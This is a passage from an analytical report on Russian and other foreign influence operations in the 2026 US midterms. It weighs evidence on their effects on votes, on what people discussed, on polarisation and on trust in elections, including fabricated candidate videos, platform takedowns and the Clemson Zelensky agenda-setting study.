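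On 14 October, X announced that it had suspended another 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, Russia and China, which it said had targeted candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum". *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) notes that X did not say how many came from each country. X also set out its rules against false voting information and said it could label posts in urgent cases. X did not suspend the account that would launch the Talarico videos, which had been open since September and posted them six days after the announcement.

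In 2024, X suspended some accounts after the federal government and researchers identified them as Russian, according to Maine Public's *X takes down accounts associated with Russian influence operation group* (2024). In the Talarico case, X acted within two days, although no agency had publicly named Russia.

Other companies also kept removing networks, including the Iranian ones on Meta's platforms and the groups OpenAI banned from ChatGPT. Google's regular reports give more detail than X's October announcement. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile and says they concerned Colombia's presidential election. Democratic lawmakers still thought the industry was doing too little. On 20 October, the day the Talarico videos appeared, DiMolfetta (2026) reported their demand for stronger safeguards in *Democrats warn tech firms of election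 security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*.

### Was exposure fast enough?

| Material | First known post | First public attribution | What happened to the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese data-centre posts | January | June | X suspended the accounts Linvill found after two or three posts each |
| Matryoshka celebrity clips | Early September | By 12 September | The network continued to post |
| Talarico videos | 20 October | 21 October | The first post and the influencers' posts were gone by late 21 October; copies remained |
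| Brown video | 26 October | 26 or 27 October | X removed the first post; copies remained on 27 October |
| Jackson video | 28 October | 2 November, on weak evidence | The television station asked X to remove it |

Public exposure of Matryoshka can't be the reason so few real people watched its clips. Their view counts stopped rising after about an hour, long before any researcher could have written about them, and the network kept posting after journalists exposed it.

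The Talarico videos are a better test, because some real people probably watched them. One showed about 857,000 views after 24 hours, and one post eventually showed more than 1.3 million. If both figures refer to the same post, about two-thirds of its views came on the first day. Graphika's attribution and X's removals could have affected only the later views.

How much a removal prevents depends on how quickly interest in a post would have faded anyway. If the rate of new views halves every h hours, removing the post after t hours prevents this share of its total views:

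share prevented = 2^(−t/h)

The influencers posted the video about 12 hours after it first appeared, and their posts were gone roughly a day later. How many views the removal prevented depends on how quickly interest faded, which nobody outside X knows. Removal after 24 hours would have prevented 6 percent of the views if interest halved every 6 hours, 25 percent if it halved every 12, and half if it halved every 24.

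Even at the highest of these figures, the prevented views would have made little difference to the vote. Under the rough assumptions used earlier, 1.3 million displayed views changed 455 votes. If X had prevented another 1.3 million views, it would have saved Talarico about 455 more votes in a race he won by almost 1.2 million.

### Weaker defences and a small effect

Federal defences were weaker than in 2024, but foreign operations still appear to have changed few votes. This suggests that the closed offices had not been the only thing limiting Russian influence on voters. However, comparing the two elections is a poor test because the attacks were different. Brandt wrote that Storm-1516 had been "remarkably quiet" before the Talarico videos, so the weaker defences may have faced a smaller campaign.

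For late propaganda videos, the best explanation is that defences make little difference to the vote. Campaign ads had very small effects in experiments even though nobody removed them or warned viewers about them. A fabricated video can likewise have little effect without being fact-checked.

Private researchers replaced the government in telling the public who was behind the videos. They were too late to prevent most of the views, but they may have discouraged news outlets from repeating the claims, an effect that view counts don't measure. Storm-1516 needs its stories to look independent of Russia. From 21 October, any reporter who looked into the accusation against Talarico could find Graphika's attribution, which gave newsrooms a strong reason not to report it as a genuine scandal. It's unknown how many would otherwise have done so.

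Researchers detected the known videos, so poorer detection can't explain why those videos had so little effect. It could mean that other operations went unnoticed, and the most worrying possibility is secret payments to influencers or campaigns. Political Wire, quoting The Washington Post, reported in October that intelligence agencies were still monitoring foreign schemes despite the cuts. The agencies may know of operations that nobody has made public.

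## Did the operations do harm without changing votes?

Experts told CNA that the real harm of foreign meddling and AI ads may have been deeper divisions and weaker trust. If so, an operation could change almost no votes and still succeed. Researchers have good evidence that Storm-1516 can change what people talk about. They have much less evidence that foreign operations deepened divisions, and Americans' confidence in elections rose after the midterms.

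### What the Zelensky stories did to the conversation

The best evidence comes from *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), the Clemson study of 11 fabricated stories about luxury purchases by Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife. The study followed each story for nine weeks, from four weeks before the week of its release to four weeks after. It measured the share of X posts about Zelensky that contained a story's distinctive words, such as "Bugatti", and the share that accused him of corruption in any words. It also measured the share of worldwide Google searches about him that contained the distinctive words.

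For each measure they estimated this equation from 99 observations (11 stories over nine weeks):

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + B₂Week2ᵢₜ + B₃Week3ᵢₜ + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here y is the share for story i in week t, and a is that story's average share in the four weeks before release. Each Week term equals 1 in its own week and 0 otherwise, so each B is that week's rise above the earlier level. The equation doesn't explain the remainder, e.

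| Measure | Before release | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with a story's words | Almost 0% | +7.6 points | +0.9 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Google searches with a story's words | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 | +0.8 |

X users mentioned Zelensky about 75,000 times a day on average, so 7.6 percent of an ordinary week's posts would be about 40,000. The share of posts implying corruption rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent, so the stories added to the accusations against him rather than only replacing others.

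That increase disappeared within a week, but the operation kept releasing new stories, and their combined effect was small but lasting. Averaged over the study's 78 weeks, the share of posts about Zelensky that implied corruption was about a tenth higher than it would otherwise have been, or roughly one extra post in every hundred.

The Google results make it less likely that bots produced the whole effect, since bots would have had to run searches as well as post. Excluding the fifth of X users with the fewest followers, who are more likely to be bots, also left the results similar or larger.

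The corruption figures are less certain than the counts of distinctive words. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, classified a random sample of 40,000 posts, and two people checked 299 of its classifications. The model's classifications matched theirs 73 percent of the time, and it missed 42 percent of the posts that they thought implied corruption. If it missed the same proportion every week, the figures would be too low but wouldn't show a false jump. But if it detected stories about yachts more easily than other accusations, the figures would exaggerate the stories' effect.

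The method also assumes that nothing else relevant happened in the weeks when the stories appeared. This is reasonable for a word like "Cartier" but less so for corruption in general. The operators may have released some stories during debates over aid to Ukraine, when people would have been arguing about corruption anyway.

Warren and colleagues also estimate that Storm-1516 influenced 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its chosen subjects throughout the period, if its other stories did equally well. But the 11 stories were only 17 percent of its known output. They shared a theme and had unusually memorable details, so less colourful stories may have drawn much less attention.

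### Talking about a story and believing it

The study measures agenda setting, meaning influence over which subjects people discuss and which aspects of them seem important. Someone who spends an evening arguing that Zelensky never bought a yacht is still discussing his money instead of Russia's invasion.

Influence operations may affect policy just by changing what people discuss. Warren and colleagues cite research on Twitter which found that legislators were more likely to follow the public in choosing which subjects to discuss than to lead it, and that they responded especially to their own supporters. A member of Congress who sees supporters discussing corruption in Kyiv may conclude that they want to cut aid to Ukraine. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the fabricated yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine. She already opposed the aid, so this shows that the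 story reached Congress but not that it changed her position.

The researchers also argue that studies such as the one of Twitter users in 2016 may understate the effect of propaganda. Those studies compare people who had Russian posts in their feeds with people who did not, but someone who never saw a post may hear the story from a friend or a politician. The propaganda then affects both groups, so the difference between them is smaller than the total effect. This is a good reason not to treat the 2016 result as proof that Russian propaganda does nothing, but it isn't evidence that the hidden effect is large.

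Fact-checking did little to change what people posted. News outlets checked nearly all of the 11 stories, often quickly, but only 0.3 percent of posts about Zelensky debunked claims of corruption, while 10.3 percent supported them. People can believe a fact-check without posting about it, so these figures are a better measure of what people repeat than of what they think.

### What this means for the midterms

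Jackson and Hendrix published their interview with Warren and Linvill on 6 December, a month after the vote. Linvill said "any marketing company would be proud of" an 8 percent share of a conversation. In his view, Storm-1516 isn't trying to change what anybody thinks. He also said it had released new stories the week before, which suggests that the midterms were only one part of a longer campaign.

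In October, Lisa Kaplan of Alethea told NPR that Russia was like "a dark money PAC." She said everyone expects such a group to run ads, and the useful question is whether the ads influence anyone.

By Linvill's standard, the videos about Talarico and Brown could have succeeded without taking a vote from either candidate. Nobody has published the measurement that would show whether they succeeded. If the accusation against Talarico had followed the pattern in the Zelensky results after 20 October, it would have taken up about 8 percent of the discussion of him in the first week and about 1 percent in the second, which ended the day before the election.

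Even 8 percent may be too high for Talarico. He was in the most expensive Senate race in history, and the more people posted about him for other reasons, the smaller the share of posts about him that one false story could make up. Storm-1516 also accused Zelensky of extravagance 11 times, while each Senate candidate faced only one known accusation, near the end of the campaign, which left little time for people to form a lasting association between the candidate and the accusation.

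### Did the operations deepen divisions?

Deeper division is harder to trace to a foreign operation than a sudden interest in a Bugatti. Americans argued about immigration, Israel and Trump every day of the campaign, and Russian posts on these subjects use the same words as American ones. The Clemson method therefore can't separate the Russian posts from the American ones.

Eady and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in the 2016 election and found no meaningful relationship between Russian posts in people's feeds and political polarisation. Their study has the weaknesses described earlier, but it is direct evidence, and it doesn't support the experts' view.

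Some divisions after the midterms had obvious domestic causes. Open Measures found that the election results worsened existing quarrels within conservative online communities. When Trump shared posts doubting the voting machines, some users were hostile because they didn't expect him to do anything about it. They were angry about a heavy defeat and about their own leaders.

The wider public was less divided than those communities might suggest. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,247 adults from 9 to 15 November. Asked who should take the lead in solving the country's problems, 47 percent chose both Trump and the Democratic leaders in Congress, 36 percent chose the Democrats alone, and 15 percent chose Trump alone. A single question asked after an election is a poor measure of how Americans feel about each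 other, but the responses show no sign of a new split.

### Trust in elections

In mid-October, about six in ten Americans were confident that officials would conduct the election fairly and accurately, according to ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident* (2026). Most were not confident that Trump would accept the results if his party lost. *Broad Public Confidence in Elections in the U.S.* (Van Green, 2026) reported that most voters expected well-run midterms, although the parties disagreed about safeguards against noncitizens voting and about whether every eligible citizen would be able to vote. *Will votes be counted accurately?* (Bowman, 2026), a review of polls for the Washington Examiner, also found broad confidence, but the parties disagreed about postal ballots.

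Public confidence in elections held up after the vote. In Pew's November survey, nearly all voters who backed Democrats were confident that their own vote was counted accurately, as were 81 percent of those who backed Republicans (Van Green, 2026, *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*). States United Democracy Center's *Survey* found more Americans confident in free, fair and secure elections than at any time since the 2024 presidential campaign. The center campaigns on election protection, but its finding is consistent with Pew's.

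These surveys are hard to reconcile with a large, general loss of trust in elections, but they don't prove that the operations had no effect on trust. People usually trust an election more when their party wins, so the Democrats' victory could have hidden some damage. People also tend to be more confident about their own ballot than about the national count. Confidence might have risen further without the Russian videos.

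PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026) reports a September poll in which majorities had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about elections and politics. They distrusted its information about foreign affairs and the environment just as much, and were more sceptical than a few years earlier. Fake clips of Democratic candidates are unlikely to make people doubt what the government says about the environment, so most of this distrust probably has other causes.

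Americans were also worried about what they saw online well before the midterms. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2025), 73 percent of American respondents were concerned about telling true news from false on the internet. Some of this concern is sensible, and it does not necessarily mean that people had lost trust.

### Perception hacking

Perception hacking, or trying to make people believe that an election is manipulated, is the most direct way for a foreign government to attack trust in elections. Just before the 2018 midterms, someone claiming to speak for Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted on a website that it had thousands of fake accounts able to sway the result. Facebook had found a far smaller network, but the boast could still have damaged trust in the election if enough people had believed it.

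DW reported that US authorities warned in 2024 of foreign operations meant to undermine confidence in elections and "stoke divisions among Americans". One Storm-1516 fake from that year purported to show Haitians voting illegally in Georgia. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue said in PolitiFact's *Russian influence operations intensified* that Russia was invested in undermining American institutions, and that elections were only a "flashpoint". She thought people should consider the long-term impact, which surveys taken within weeks of an election cannot measure.

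In 2026, the clearest attempts to make people distrust the count came from Americans. Many of the accounts that spread the election-day rumours about power cuts and faulty machines had made similar claims about earlier elections. There is no well-documented Storm-1516 video about the voting itself. Matryoshka's false view counts somewhat resembled perception hacking, because they made a weak operation look powerful.

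### When people dismiss true recordings

The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it is for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". A voter who thinks one damaging clip in 20 is fake has little reason to believe a denial, but the same denial would sound reasonable if the voter thought half of them were fake.

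Politicians can dismiss real images as AI-generated without any foreign government being involved. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a genuine photograph of her rally in Detroit.

Experiments suggest that the tactic works in some circumstances. For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. Such claims won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video. Most people still regarded video as strong evidence then, but convincing face swaps may since have made such claims more effective against it.

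The fake newscasts about Brown and Jackson could have a similar effect on local news. A viewer who sees WABI disown a report that carried its name has some reason to doubt the station's next genuine one. Bode and Groome describe survey data, presented by Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, in which the possible effect of AI-generated content on public trust was one of election officials' main concerns. The officials regard trust as their most valuable asset. Their answers don't show how many voters have stopped trusting them.

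### Can warnings lower trust?

Warnings about fakes can also make people doubt true information. In two experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) gave some participants a general warning about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made people more likely to think real videos were fake, and it didn't help them tell the two apart.

Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem when they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) found that sweeping warnings about disinformation lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy and raised support for restrictions on online speech.

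Such experiments suggest that a specific warning is safer than a general one. Graphika's attribution gave people a reason to distrust two videos about Talarico, whereas advice to be suspicious of any political video would also apply to genuine footage. Participants answer questions soon after reading a warning, so the results don't show how long their doubts last.

### How much of the harm is foreign?

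Domestic politicians had much larger audiences than the Russian networks and made some of the same claims. Trump made his accusations about China and election data in a televised address, and American campaigns paid to promote hundreds of AI-made ads. Even the most popular Matryoshka posts in September drew only dozens of interactions.

Open Measures saw the election-night rumours fade considerably after Trump said he would accept the results, which gives a rough idea of his influence. The size of the Democratic victory may also have helped, since it is harder to believe that someone stole dozens of seats than one. But if foreign accounts had been sustaining the rumours, his statement would probably have made less difference.

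Nobody can say exactly how much of the damage is foreign and how much is domestic, because Storm-1516 builds on arguments Americans are already having. Once a politician repeats one of its stories, both the politician and the Russian who invented it have contributed to the harm. The foreign share is probably small for a broad belief such as "elections are rigged", which Americans had heard from their own leaders for years, but it is much larger for a particular fabricated accusation. Haya Akbik, for example, would not have had to deny claims she never made if the operation had not existed.

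### The case against alarm

Sceptics think that people who warn about foreign propaganda regularly exaggerate its power. Reason's *U.S. Voters Are 'Vulnerable' to 'Foreign Manipulation,' No Matter How Inept* (2022) argued that journalists covering the previous midterms were unfazed by the lack of evidence that Russian posts had any meaningful impact. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* likewise said that the "sky is falling" account of AI in the 2024 election rested on very little evidence. Six weeks before that election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned about misleading AI content.

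The same kind of warning returned before the 2026 midterms. A month before the vote, The Fulcrum presented a Just Security analysis under the title *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The claim was hedged with "could", and a warning isn't wrong merely because the worst did not happen. But the threat had looked similar in 2024, and the weak results that year should have made people more cautious about such warnings.

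*Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says the reasons such warnings keep coming include self-serving claims by industry, academics and experts, competition for attention, and political opportunism. It also accepts that some of the concern is genuine. Companies that sell detection tools and researchers who need grants benefit when a threat looks serious, but this does not make their findings false. Several of the people quoted most often in 2026, including Linvill, have said plainly that persuasion is difficult.

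A more serious charge is that alarm about foreign operations helps the propagandists. Warren and colleagues accept that overstating the impact of these operations can embolden those who run them. They quote *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat*, by Belogolova and colleagues, which warns of a "conspiratorial outlook" in which people treat dissenters as mouthpieces for foreign spies. An American who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills has reason to resent the suggestion that Chinese bots are behind the protest. The same article warns that playing down the threat also helps propagandists.

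Experiments show that general warnings can lower trust in the short term, but nobody has confirmed the sceptics' claim that coverage of the Russian videos did so in 2026. Confidence in elections rose despite both the videos and the warnings, which is evidence against a large effect from either.

Gavin Wilde, who has written about foreign propaganda and American politics, is more concerned about how governments respond. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma, he discussed the danger that democracies will needlessly restrict information and so imitate the authoritarian states they oppose. This worry is reasonable, given the finding that warnings increase support for restrictions. The US government instead closed offices in 2025 and left most public warnings before the midterms to researchers and the press.
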